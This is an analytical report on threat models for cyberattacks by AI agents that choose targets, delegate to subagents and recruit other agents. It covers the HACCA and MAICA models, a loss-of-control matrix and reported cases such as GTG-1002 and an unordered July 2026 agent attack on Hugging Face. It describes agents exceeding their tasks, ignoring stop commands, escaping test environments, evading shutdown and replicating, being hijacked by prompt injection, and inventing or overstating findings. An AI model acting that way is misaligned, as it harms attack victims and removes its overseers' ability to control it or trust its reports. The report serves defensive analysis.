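# Threat Models for Cyberattacks by AI Agents That Act and Delegate

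## Who starts, divides and joins an attack

A threat model describes who might attack a computer system, what they want, what they can do, and the assumptions the defence relies on. In most threat models for cyberattacks, the attacker is a person. This has become harder to take for granted since late 2025, because AI agents have done much of the work in some attacks. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

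AI agents have carried out attacks both with and without orders from people. In a 2025 espionage campaign that ran largely on Anthropic's Claude model, people reportedly still selected the targets and approved the theft of data (Congressional Research Service, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, 2026). In July 2026, about 700 agents at the AI developer OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had ordered the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the operation from the agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A defence that works in one of these cases may fail in the other.

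### What a threat model contains

Engineers write threat models partly to decide which threats to ignore. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) advise people who write internet standards to describe the capabilities they assume an attacker has, both to identify the threats that matter and to rule others out of scope. Engineers have to rule out some threats, because a sufficiently determined and well-funded attacker can break nearly any system. Rescorla and Korver's own model of the internet assumes that the attacker controls almost all the traffic between two computers but has compromised neither computer. An engineer who accepts this model will protect the traffic and put much less effort into the case where one of the machines is compromised, which is sensible as long as that case stays rare.

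In the instrument model, a person chooses the target and directs the attack, and AI carries out parts of it. This model applies an older view of hacking software to AI. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes the traditional tool as a "passive instrument" of the operator's intent, citing Nessus, which scans for weaknesses, and Metasploit, which delivers the code that exploits them.

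Attacks that nobody ordered have no obvious place in the standard vocabulary. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has a definition of *threat source* that covers both the intentional exploitation of a weakness and a situation that may trigger one by accident. An agent might, without being told to, break into a server because the server holds something useful for its task. No person would have intended the break-in, but it would hardly be an accident in the way a mistyped command is.

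### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is an attack in which someone gets into a network and acts inside it. The usual reference for its stages is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The current version divides attacks on corporate networks into 15 "tactics" and has new entries for techniques that use AI or focus on it (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Five stages are enough to follow the cases here.

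Reconnaissance is gathering information to plan the operation. Entry means getting into the network, perhaps with a stolen password or through a software flaw. A flaw is a zero-day if the vendor does not know about it when the attacker exploits it. The first account an attacker reaches seldom has access to the valuable systems, so the next stage is gaining privileges, or higher-level permissions. The attacker then moves between machines, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA describes as pivoting through multiple systems and accounts on the way to the objective. Exfiltration is the theft of data from the network. An attacker usually also needs command and control, the channel that carries orders to compromised machines and brings results back. Command and control has its own row in the copy of MITRE's table that the security company CyberArk published.

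MITRE describes each stage as something "the adversary", in the singular, is trying to do. A defender who works through the stages learns what happened and roughly in what order, but not who decided on it, because two intrusions with identical stages can differ completely in that respect.

### Agents, subagents and orchestrators

Agents are fairly simple technology. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, describes them as typically just language models that use tools in a loop and respond to feedback from their environment. In the loop described in *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), the model writes a plan, selects a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, uses it, evaluates the outcome and decides on the next step. It may also store notes in memory and look things up in outside sources. A single request can lead to dozens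 of actions.

Anthropic's guide distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the path in advance and the model only fills in the steps. Someone can roughly predict what a workflow will do by inspecting it, but an agent's path depends on what it finds along the way.

An orchestrator is the agent or program that assigns tasks to other agents and collects the results. A subagent is an agent that works on part of another agent's task. In the design that Anthropic documents for its customers, the orchestrator decides at run time which subtasks to create, and each subagent receives its subtask along with the original task for context. So the person who typed the request may never see the list of subtasks. Coding products use this design for legitimate work, such as changing many files at once.

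An agent collective is a group of many agents that share information and tasks, with or without an orchestrator. A large population of agents can have few people behind it. Csernatoni and Pawlak give the example of Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. About 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each.

### Four questions for comparing attacks

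Four questions bring out the differences that a list of stages misses:

- Who chose the target?
- Who divided the work?
- Who brought in the participants?
- Who could stop it?

An agent, rather than a person, initiates an attack when it chooses to attack a target that no person named or approved. An agent delegates when it splits work into tasks and assigns them to other agents. It can do either without the other. A lone agent may initiate an attack and carry it out, and an orchestrator may delegate every part of an attack that a person chose.

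Recruitment means bringing in agents that were not part of the operation. An agent can start new agents, as an orchestrator does when it launches subagents. It can persuade agents that are already running for another purpose, as some did during the Hugging Face attack. Or it can hijack them, often through prompt injection, which is text planted where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) traces this weakness to the design of language models, which cannot strictly separate instructions from the data they process. It also describes attackers using an agent as a stepping stone because the agent has permissions that they lack. People can hijack agents too, and most of the known techniques come from people. Persuasion and hijacking can be hard to tell apart, since both may consist of a message that an agent reads and acts on. In hijacking, the agent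 takes the message for an order from someone entitled to give one, rather than a request from another party.

Whoever launched an agent is the natural candidate to stop it, but may not be able to. Stopping an attack requires a working way to halt the agent and someone who knows that the attack is happening. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a user asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions without acting on them. The agent lost that restriction when its software condensed the conversation history. It began deleting e-mails and ignored repeated stop commands until the user terminated the process by hand.

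### One theft in three versions

In a hypothetical attack, someone or something copies an online clothes shop's customer database. Who starts, divides and joins the attack can vary while the loss stays the same.

In one version, a thief who wants to sell the records uses a chatbot. The chatbot summarises what is publicly known about the shop, drafts a deceptive e-mail to an employee, and explains technical messages that the thief does not understand. The thief must personally send the e-mail, log in with the password the employee reveals, search the network and copy the data.

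In another case, the thief gives an orchestrator the name of the shop, asks for the customer database and goes to bed. The orchestrator starts subagents for reconnaissance and passes their findings to others that try to break in. When a subagent gets stuck, the orchestrator gives its task to a new one with different instructions. By morning the data is on the thief's computer.

In the last version, no person sets out to steal anything. A manager at a consultancy asks several agents to forecast next winter's demand for coats. One agent finds the public sales figures too coarse, works out that the shop's customer records would improve the forecast, and finds a way into the shop's network. It posts this on the board where the agents share interim results. Three others put aside their own work to join in. One works on gaining privileges, another looks for the database, and the third copies it,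 and on Friday the manager receives an unusually good forecast.

| | Thief with a chatbot | Thief with an orchestrator | Agents on a forecasting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | The thief | The thief | An agent (initiation) |
| Who divided the work? | The thief, who does nearly all of it | The orchestrator (delegation) | The agents among themselves (delegation) |
| Who brought in the participants? | Nobody; the thief works alone | The orchestrator, by starting subagents | The manager, for the forecast; an agent, by persuasion, for the theft |
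| Who could stop it? | The thief, at every step; the shop, if it notices | The thief, if the stop command works; the model's supplier or the shop, if they notice | The manager, the model's supplier or the shop, but only once one of them notices |

The thief with the chatbot fits the instrument model exactly. The thief with the orchestrator still fits it with respect to the target, but "carries out parts of it" must now cover nearly everything after the launch. The forecasting agents do not fit the model.

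### What the word "autonomous" hides

The Congressional Research Service explains "agentic" as "autonomous, or independent". In that sense the orchestrator and the forecasting agents are equally autonomous, because no person approves any step of either theft. But a person started only one of the thefts. The term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA), from 2026, has the same ambiguity. It means a system able to run whole campaigns at the level of top criminal or state groups, whether it works for a thief or on its own initiative.

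Attacks that run without a person in the loop are older than language models. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, needs no one to direct it after its release. Saito and colleagues, who ask when a civilian who launches an AI attack in wartime counts as taking part in the fighting, compare the worm to a landmine. The person who releases a worm or lays a mine sets the rule by which it acts in advance, and only the choice of victim is left to chance. An orchestrator, however, works out which weaknesses to exploit, and when, after its operator has left. If it starts subagents, their goals also come from the system, so the harm is one step further from anything a person wrote.

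One proposal is a five-level scale of how much a person specifies at launch. At Level 1, the person specifies the target, the method and the steps. At Level 2, they specify the target and the type of method, and at Level 3, only the target. At Level 4, they set a scope, such as one installation, and the system picks the machines within it. At Level 5, they give only an objective. The scale is independent of autonomy, since a person can launch the same system at any level. Requiring someone to approve each action during the run does not change the level either.

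The thief who names the shop and leaves the choice of machines to the orchestrator would be at about Level 4. A thief who asked for the customer records of any clothes shop would be at Level 5. By the definition above, the orchestrator would then have initiated the attack on this particular shop, even though a person ordered a theft. The boundary is not sharp. Saito and colleagues put a political hacker at Level 5 even though, in their description, the hacker has specified the target organisation.

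The scale also fits the coat forecast badly. Saito and colleagues rate the inbox case at Level 5 because the user gave the agent only a goal. By that reasoning, the manager also belongs at Level 5, alongside someone who asked for stolen records, although the manager's goal did not include an attack. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between malicious use, in which the AI is a tool and the threat actor is human, and loss of control, in which the system acts outside human direction.

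Even when no person instructed the agent to attack, people built and trained the model, and the manager gave it tools and a task. Bollinger and colleagues call this history the system's lineage and expect investigators to be able to trace it, at least early on. They also warn that phrases such as "pursuing goals" borrow from human intention. Here, an agent "chooses" or "decides" when the choice comes from its own processing and was not part of any person's instruction. These words don't imply anything about whether the agent wants something.

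### The assumptions at stake

The instrument model rests on four assumptions about the attacker: a human motive, human working speed, a limited crew, and an operator whom the law can deter or the police can arrest. None of these was ever exact. Worms spread faster than any crew could type, and hackers who work for a state can often count on its protection. Still, according to Bollinger and colleagues, the existing frameworks for profiling attackers presuppose human motivations, human timescales and the limits of human minds and organisations.

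The thief with the orchestrator can attack faster and with fewer people than defenders have assumed. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that defenders are used to intrusions that unfold over hours and days, and that a single operator can now deploy hundreds or thousands of agents at once. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that agents can do work that normally requires teams of sophisticated hackers. But the thief still wants money and wants to avoid prison, so a defender can still ask who would pay for the records, and the police still have someone to look for.

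In the case of the forecasting agents, motive doesn't help identify the attacker either. A shop that asks who might profit from its customer list will think of fraudsters and competitors, and is unlikely to suspect agents working on a coat forecast. Attribution, which means establishing which machine, model, account, person or organisation is behind an attack and who must answer for it, might lead investigators to the consultancy but to no further culprit. Bollinger and colleagues note that nobody can interview a rogue AI or debrief its associates. A court could perhaps still hold the consultancy liable, and that prospect might make managers supervise their agents more closely. It would deter only carelessness, because no person at the consultancy ever considered whether to steal the data.

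## Published threat models of autonomous attackers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published at least four threat models in which an AI system runs most or all of an attack. The models differ in how much a person would still do. At one extreme, a person directs the agent, and at the other, the agent has escaped its developer and has no operator. None of the four draws on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so that attack is a fair test of them.

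### Agents under orders

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts which work on AI security deserved attention first. Modeling how an AI system could attack the infrastructure that hosts it ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

In this threat, an insider, a criminal group, a state or another AI system directs an agent to serve its own goals, such as stealing data. The agent may not need exceptional skill, because it already has access to the network and permissions there. Gekker and colleagues compare the agent to an insider because of this access. But it can also act at the scale of an outside attack, which could overwhelm security teams used to watching a few trusted employees.

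They add in a note that most of the same work would help if a model attacked with nobody directing it. They also cite research in which agents given harmless tasks exploited weaknesses and disabled defences when something blocked them. The agenda therefore addresses attacks that a model initiates, but only peripherally.

A military AI cyber agent, or MAICA, would get much less direction. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) expect states to build such systems to threaten each other's electricity, fuel and water. A small state might also want one as a "dead hand" that retaliates if an enemy destroys the state's leadership.

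In their worked example, the sponsor's only instruction is to disrupt elections in a certain country. An "operations module" (an orchestrator in this report's terms) chooses the electoral commission as its target and assigns each stage of the intrusion to specialised modules. It learns from stolen documents that the commission prints its voter rolls a week before polling day, so it wipes the registration data eight days before polling day. The sponsor ordered an attack but did not name the commission, so this would be Level 5 on Saito and colleagues' scale.

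Dubber and Lazar found existing AI tools for six of the seven steps in a standard model of cyberattacks. In mid-2025, a reliable operations module was still missing. They think an arms race would push states to deploy military AI cyber agents (MAICAs) before testing them properly, and that a MAICA could then copy itself across many networks. Defenders could easily switch off a single copy in one data centre, but if there were a thousand copies, they would have to find them all. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model split between distant machines would run slowly, and expect engineers to need a few more years to solve this.

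They also answer the objection that such a system would be too fragile to work unsupervised, arguing that networks are easier to navigate than battlefields because traffic follows well-specified formats. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without adapting to anything. This answers only part of the objection, because a MAICA would have to follow a plan for weeks without losing track of it, and the worms had no plan to follow.

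### The HACCA: a hacking group without people

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, presents the most detailed of the four models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published it in March 2026. The report takes its threshold for a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) from a RAND scale of attackers that runs from amateurs to the top operations of the United States, China and Russia. A HACCA must at least match the middle category, in which about ten experienced hackers spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article based on the report, sets a higher bar of roughly tens of hackers and at least $1 million.

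The system must also be able to "initiate and carry out" such operations without supervision. Because this requirement concerns ability, a HACCA that only ever attacks targets chosen by its operator still qualifies.

A HACCA needs two sets of capabilities. The offensive set covers attacks in many stages on well-defended networks, over weeks or longer. The operational set keeps the system itself going, and Ee and colleagues divide it into five tactics:

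- Set up and maintain infrastructure. An early HACCA might need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips. Renting access to a company's model would be cheaper, but the company could cut it off.
- Coordinate, command and control. An agent can take the commanding role that a person usually fills, or a "swarm" of agents can decide by voting, with no commander.
- Acquire computing power and money. The agents in one set of tests cited in the report could start cloud servers but failed every identity check.
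- Evade detection and shutdown.
- Adapt and improve, for instance by starting more copies or upgrading the software around the model.

A human operator could do some of this for a HACCA. But each intervention gives investigators another chance to identify the operator, so even attackers who want control have a reason to give it up.

Ee and colleagues are less confident than Dubber and Lazar that such a system could hide. The files of a large open model take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, about 100,000 times as much as a large piece of malware. Ee and colleagues expect these large files and heavy processor use to give defenders clearer signals than ordinary malware does. Dubber and Lazar point to past thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that victims failed to notice in time. Whether such a system could hide probably depends on the victim.

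### When HACCAs might arrive

The forecast is for some time between late 2028 and mid-2030. It is based on the "task-time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measured a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on software tasks for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and found that the horizon for such tasks doubles about every seven months. For cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025, with a doubling time of about eight months.

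Ee and colleagues assume that a HACCA needs a horizon of one working month, or about 192 hours. The number of doublings still to go is the base-2 logarithm of 192 divided by the current horizon:

- For software tasks, log₂(192 ÷ 6.57) ≈ 4.9 doublings. At seven months each, that leads to the last quarter of 2028.
- For cyber tasks, log₂(192 ÷ 1.33) ≈ 7.2 doublings. At eight months each, that leads to the second quarter of 2030.

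They call this a naive extrapolation, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a HACCA needs a six-month horizon, the window shifts to between 2030 and early 2032. A 50 per cent success rate may also be too low a standard, since one mistake can expose a whole operation. At 80 per cent reliability, GPT-5.2's horizon was only 55 minutes, and the same calculation for software then gives mid-2030. But an attacker who can easily retry needs only an occasional success.

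Progress can also be sudden. According to Just Security, the security company Irregular found that leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60 per cent by late autumn.

### Two tail risks

Ee and colleagues single out two unlikely but potentially catastrophic outcomes, one of which is an unintended nuclear crisis. Rival states have hacked each other for decades with little escalation, and no state treated Russia's NotPetya attack as grounds for war. Ee and colleagues expect this restraint to hold when civilian systems are attacked, because governments would have time to talk.

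They are concerned about military networks that carry both conventional and nuclear functions. HACCAs would make attacks on military systems cheaper and so more frequent, and would fail less predictably than ordinary malware. A government that found an intruder near its nuclear command system during a crisis might conclude that a first strike had begun. A Russian missile reaches the United States about 25 minutes after launch, which leaves little time to investigate. American commanders have rated the cyber threat to their system as "fairly minimal", largely because the equipment is old and poorly connected, but modernisation will partly remove that protection.

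In the other outcome, the operator permanently loses control of a HACCA. This could happen if the system's own goals diverge from the operator's, an adversary hijacks it, or several agents interact in unplanned ways. In the report's fictional scenario, an American intelligence agency tests a HACCA in 2029, and the system escapes the test environment. Months later, researchers in several countries notice an unfamiliar and very capable attacker.

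To remain a threat after escaping, a HACCA would have to pay for its own computing, keep its goals from drifting, and defeat its developer's attempts to reprogram it or switch it off. Ee and colleagues expect early HACCAs to fail to sustain themselves. Even a population that did sustain itself might amount to "roaches of the internet", a nuisance that police contain as they do cybercriminals. Containment could fail if AI systems learned to improve cheaply after deployment, or if a weak or hostile state sheltered the HACCAs' machines in return for money or intelligence. Ee and colleagues call such deals between HACCAs and states highly speculative.

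### Attackers with no operator

*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a misaligned agent that attacks without an operator. The author, who comes from cybersecurity, treats the agent as an intelligent insider whose goal is to run copies of itself on computers that nobody monitors. The agent proceeds through six tactics: discovery, defence evasion, resource acquisition, exfiltration, replication and persistence. The author assumes that the agent is capable enough to carry them out and does not address how it became misaligned.

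The matrix lists 25 techniques and grades each by how much of it agents have done. Four are graded "full" and fifteen "partial", while the other six exist only as proposals. All four "full" grades cite the 2025 espionage campaign that ran on Claude, in which people reportedly chose the targets. So the best evidence of what a rogue agent could do comes largely from agents that were working for someone. It shows that agents are able to carry out these techniques, but it is little evidence of whether they would do so unprompted.

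In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The company advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks require "continuous human direction", proceed step by step, or depend on how much one human attacker can keep track of. It also predicts that other attackers will soon use such collectives deliberately, and with more sophistication than its own agents showed in this unintended attack. A person would then choose the target again, as in the instrument model.

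In the same report, OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages between them. The two descriptions are compatible, since rare circumstances can reveal common abilities. But OpenAI has an interest in presenting its failure as a lesson for the whole industry.

| Threat model | Attacker | Goal | Required capabilities | Human control |
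|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekker and colleagues | A person, group or other AI system that directs an agent | Whatever the director wants | Using access the agent already has | Someone usually directs the attack |
| Dubber and Lazar | A state, until it loses control | Damaging or threatening critical infrastructure | Planning a whole operation; spreading copies | An objective at launch |
| Ee and colleagues | A state, criminal group or contractor, or the HACCA itself | Espionage, theft or sabotage; unpredictable if rogue | Matching ten hackers for months; keeping itself running | Optional |
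| *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* | One misaligned agent | Copies on unmonitored computers | Evading oversight, gaining resources, replicating | None; the agent resists it |
| OpenAI | An agent collective, accidental or deliberate | Finishing a task, or whatever the attacker wants | Sharing discoveries and combining weaknesses | Not continuous |

### Many ordinary agents

In July 2026, hundreds of agents on separate test runs began to cooperate and attacked an outside company. None of the four earlier threat models describes this, though some come close.

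Ee and colleagues have a category for failures among many agents, such as when agents attacking overlapping networks accidentally cause outages in allied systems. These agents are already being used as weapons, and the danger is that they interfere with each other. The agents in the swarm under their second tactic do cooperate, but they all belong to one deployment. Just Security warns more generally that interactions between agents may have unanticipated effects. This warning covers the July attack but is too general to have helped anyone prepare for it.

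*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* covers rogue agents that launch subagents or hire people to get past identity checks. It has no entry for persuading other agents, the form of recruitment that mattered in July. The paper interprets research on groups of agents as showing that such groups tend to break down, and suggests that a compartmentalised network of agents might not be achievable.

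Gekker and colleagues knew that agents with harmless tasks could turn to hacking, and they warned that an attacker who compromises one agent could spread its influence to others. Under a separate item in the same chapter, they proposed provable limits on how much information agents could pass to one another through shared infrastructure. They did not describe agents with harmless tasks passing each other the means for an attack, with no attacker directing any of them.

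### Forecasts by analogy

One fair objection to these threat models is that they forecast by analogy. The HACCA is modelled on a criminal gang, the rogue agent on a disloyal employee, and the MAICA partly on a nuclear deterrent. Each analogy may assume features that an AI system does not have. Gangs need income and hideouts, so a HACCA that operates independently must find money and computers. OpenAI's agents did not have to find either, because they ran on OpenAI's machines at OpenAI's expense. An attack that nobody ordered therefore requires fewer resources of the agent's own than the HACCA report suggests, as long as the developer does not notice that it is funding the attack.

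The insider comparison has a similar problem with motive. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, proposed a warning scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which still called loss of control a "hypothetical state". In August, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applied the scale to that summer's incidents and placed them at Level 2, where unauthorised behaviour has moved from tests to real systems. But IST found no sign that the agents had a broader goal; they were, or appeared to be, focused on completing their task. An agent that breaks into a server to pass a test may have no interest in preserving itself afterwards.

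Three of the four models rely on METR's measurements of task length, and Asher Brass Gershovich co-wrote both the HACCA report and the AI Security Priorities agenda. The agreement among the four models is therefore weaker evidence that autonomous attackers are coming than four independent judgements would be.

Still, the analogies predicted the stages of the attack well. Hugging Face wrote in a 16 July disclosure, quoted by Cyber Daily, that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. However, the forecast barely covered attacks with no attacker behind them.

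Security companies disagree about what kind of event the attack was. Sophos, in *When the Attacker Is an AI Agent*, accepts that AI has now shown it can carry out an intrusion from start to finish, but calls the case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* puts the agents at the top of the company's autonomy scale but still treats the operator's poor monitoring as the greater concern. Both readings are reasonable for this attack, but they would offer little reassurance to a company facing a collective that someone had launched on purpose.

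### What later events have tested

The July attack settled some of the technical doubts. It was the kind of end-to-end operation that Dubber and Lazar found missing in 2025, although nobody had built an operations module for it. An escape from a test environment also came three years earlier than in the HACCA report's scenario. Two grades in the rogue-agent matrix now look too low. They reflected a lack of evidence that agents could defeat layered containment, and near-zero success at building robust command and control. IST notes that the agents improvised a command-and-control channel during roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

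The more alarming predictions remain untested. In the July attack, no AI attacker funded itself for months, survived a determined effort to shut it down or caused a crisis between nuclear powers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Ee and colleagues broadly adopt this usage and reserve "loss of control" for significant damage that is very hard to contain. The July attack was a deviation by that standard, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing.

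It is too early to judge the forecast of 2028 to 2030, but the July attack exposed a weakness in the method. The task-time horizon measures how long a task a single agent can finish. In the attack, agents built on each other's discoveries, so none had to sustain the whole operation alone. Ee and colleagues warned that the tests leave out coordination between agents, and they listed it among the skills whose absence might delay HACCAs. Coordination could also make HACCAs arrive sooner, if many agents with horizons of hours can together do what the forecast requires of one agent with a month-long horizon.

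## Reports of attacks that people launched with AI agents

Most of what outsiders know about criminals and spies using agents comes from threat-intelligence reports, which describe who is attacking whom and how. Companies that supply the models or sell protection against attackers publish these reports. Those from August 2025 to November 2026 cover attacks with very different amounts of human direction, from a criminal working alongside a single agent to people setting up a system and letting it run. Someone wanted an attack in every case, but in the more automated ones it is often unclear who picked the victims.

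### An extortionist with a coding agent

In mid-2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and extort money from its owners. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic calls the criminal GTG-2002 (GTG is short for "generative threat group").

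The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files rather than locking them the way ransomware does. The ransoms in the notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also mentions demands above $500,000.

The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions for the agent, with preferred methods, rules for ranking targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped the criminal gain privileges and move between machines, and sorted the stolen data. It also made decisions one might expect a criminal to make personally, such as which data to steal and how much to demand, based on the victims' finances. It drafted notes that mentioned the regulators each victim had to fear.

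It is hard to say whether the criminal or the agent chose the targets. The agent scanned for and found vulnerable systems, and the criminal had supplied the rules for ranking them. In August 2025, Anthropic concluded that the AI had made strategic and tactical decisions about targeting. In November, it cited the same findings as an example of operations in which humans were still "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be accurate if the criminal was at the keyboard and usually took the agent's advice.

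Anthropic mentions no subagents in this case, so the criminal apparently assigned the work and brought in the only agent. The criminal could have stopped at any point. Anthropic could also intervene, and it banned the accounts, but a ban doesn't retrieve stolen data.

Outsiders cannot check how much of the planning came from the agent, because the instruction file, ransom note and "profit plan" that Anthropic published are simulated examples.

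### An espionage campaign with human approvals

The spies Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 used the same coding agent but gave it far less attention. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

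The operators began by entering a target. After that, they mostly made decisions at the points where an intrusion became more serious:

- whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in
- whether to use stolen passwords to reach further machines
- which data to take and keep

MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reported four to six human decision points in each attempted intrusion. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the person's part took five to 20 minutes.

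The attackers' framework split each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing a password, and gave them to subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. The subagents were therefore less likely to detect that they were helping to steal from a government agency, which they might otherwise have refused to do.

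Anthropic is less clear about whether Claude split the attacks into tasks. In one passage, the framework uses Claude to do this. In another, Claude is only the "execution engine", while separate "orchestration logic" tracks the attack, moves it from phase to phase and collects the results. Either arrangement counts as delegation once Claude or the surrounding program assigns work to agents. But in the second, people may have written much of the plan into the program in advance.

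The best-known finding, that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, is hard to interpret. Anthropic applies the figure to "tactical" work and puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". It cites the tempo and volume of requests as evidence but doesn't show the calculation. In its two timed examples, the person accounts for between 1 and 14 per cent of the minutes worked. None of these numbers measures how much control the person had. An employee who needs a manager's signature four times during a project may do nearly all the work and still be unable to start or finish it alone.

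The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An orchestrator wastes some time if it passes an invented password to a subagent, but it may end the operation too early if it tells its operator about a theft that did not happen.

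Outside security researchers objected that they could not verify the report. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same group in their own networks. The attackers had also relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, which raised the question of what was new. Anthropic says the new part was how the framework coordinated these tools. That is plausible, but it depends on Anthropic's estimate of how much the AI did on its own, which nobody outside the company can check.

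The operators could have stopped an intrusion by withholding an approval. Anthropic could cut off their access to the model, and it spent ten days investigating the campaign and banning accounts as it identified them.

### The same method in other hands

By September 2026, attackers of every kind that Anthropic investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its hacking cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attacks, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Attackers can now download a framework, such as PentAGI, instead of building their own.

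One case is an espionage operation, GTG-20006, that Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state hacking. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and focused particularly on drone technology. Agents researched and sent deceptive e-mails, watched for successful break-ins, and rebuilt the group's hacking tools whenever security products detected them. A person intervened mainly to refine the instructions for these workflows.

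Financially motivated attackers used agents in a similar way. Anthropic suspects that several of them belonged to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. One of them broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work.

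Members of this group also stole access keys for AI services from their victims, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such thefts make it less clear who could stop an attack, because the supplier sees the activity on a legitimate customer's account. SecurityBrief US reported a related case, found by Google, in which an intruder set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account and requested more graphics processors for them. Ee and colleagues expect a HACCA to acquire computing power for itself, whereas in these cases people were already stealing it for their agents.

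### Credential theft in under six hours

The September issue of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series by Google's threat-intelligence group, describes an even faster attack. According to CyberInsider's summary, a financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large-scale operation to steal login credentials in less than six hours.

The attacker had compromised an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026, and combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and predefined instructions for agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that agents also carried out the initial compromise. The two versions therefore differ on whether the person took the riskiest step, breaking in, before automating the theft, or left that step to agents too.

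In both versions, the attacker decided to steal credentials in bulk and started the agents. Bulk theft does not require a person to select each victim, so the attacker may have chosen only the kind of target. The agents planned and built much of the operation within the instructions they received.

Six hours is short enough that a company whose security staff go home in the evening might not notice until the next morning. Google says it disrupted several of the campaigns in its report by disabling accounts and other assets, according to SecurityBrief US.

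### CyberStrikeAI: 44 agents on an exposed server

TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, recounts that a series of Japanese organisations reported data leaks from their web systems in autumn 2026, and that the government's cybersecurity office issued an alert on 9 October. TrendAI analysed three servers that attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a different relationship between people and AI on each server.

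On one server, AI had only helped an experienced hacker write tools and scripts for at least six campaigns. On another, a person led a 24-day campaign and used a language model to speed up planning and programming. This attacker also targeted other people's AI services to get computing capacity cheaply.

The third server ran CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own systems to find weaknesses. The tool divided the work among 44 agents, which covered the stages from reconnaissance to exfiltration and generated fake login pages in Japanese. There were reports on at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, all in the same format with an index of the evidence. TrendAI took this uniformity as a sign that the tool had run the process, since a person's notes would have been less regular.

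That is a reasonable inference about who organised the work, but who chose the targets is less clear, because an operator could have typed in all 19 names. TrendAI says these organisations underwent "validation activity", which means that the platform tested whether suspected weaknesses were real, so 19 is not a count of thefts.

The operator could presumably have switched the platform off, but defenders had no obvious supplier to ask for help because TrendAI does not know which models the 44 agents used.

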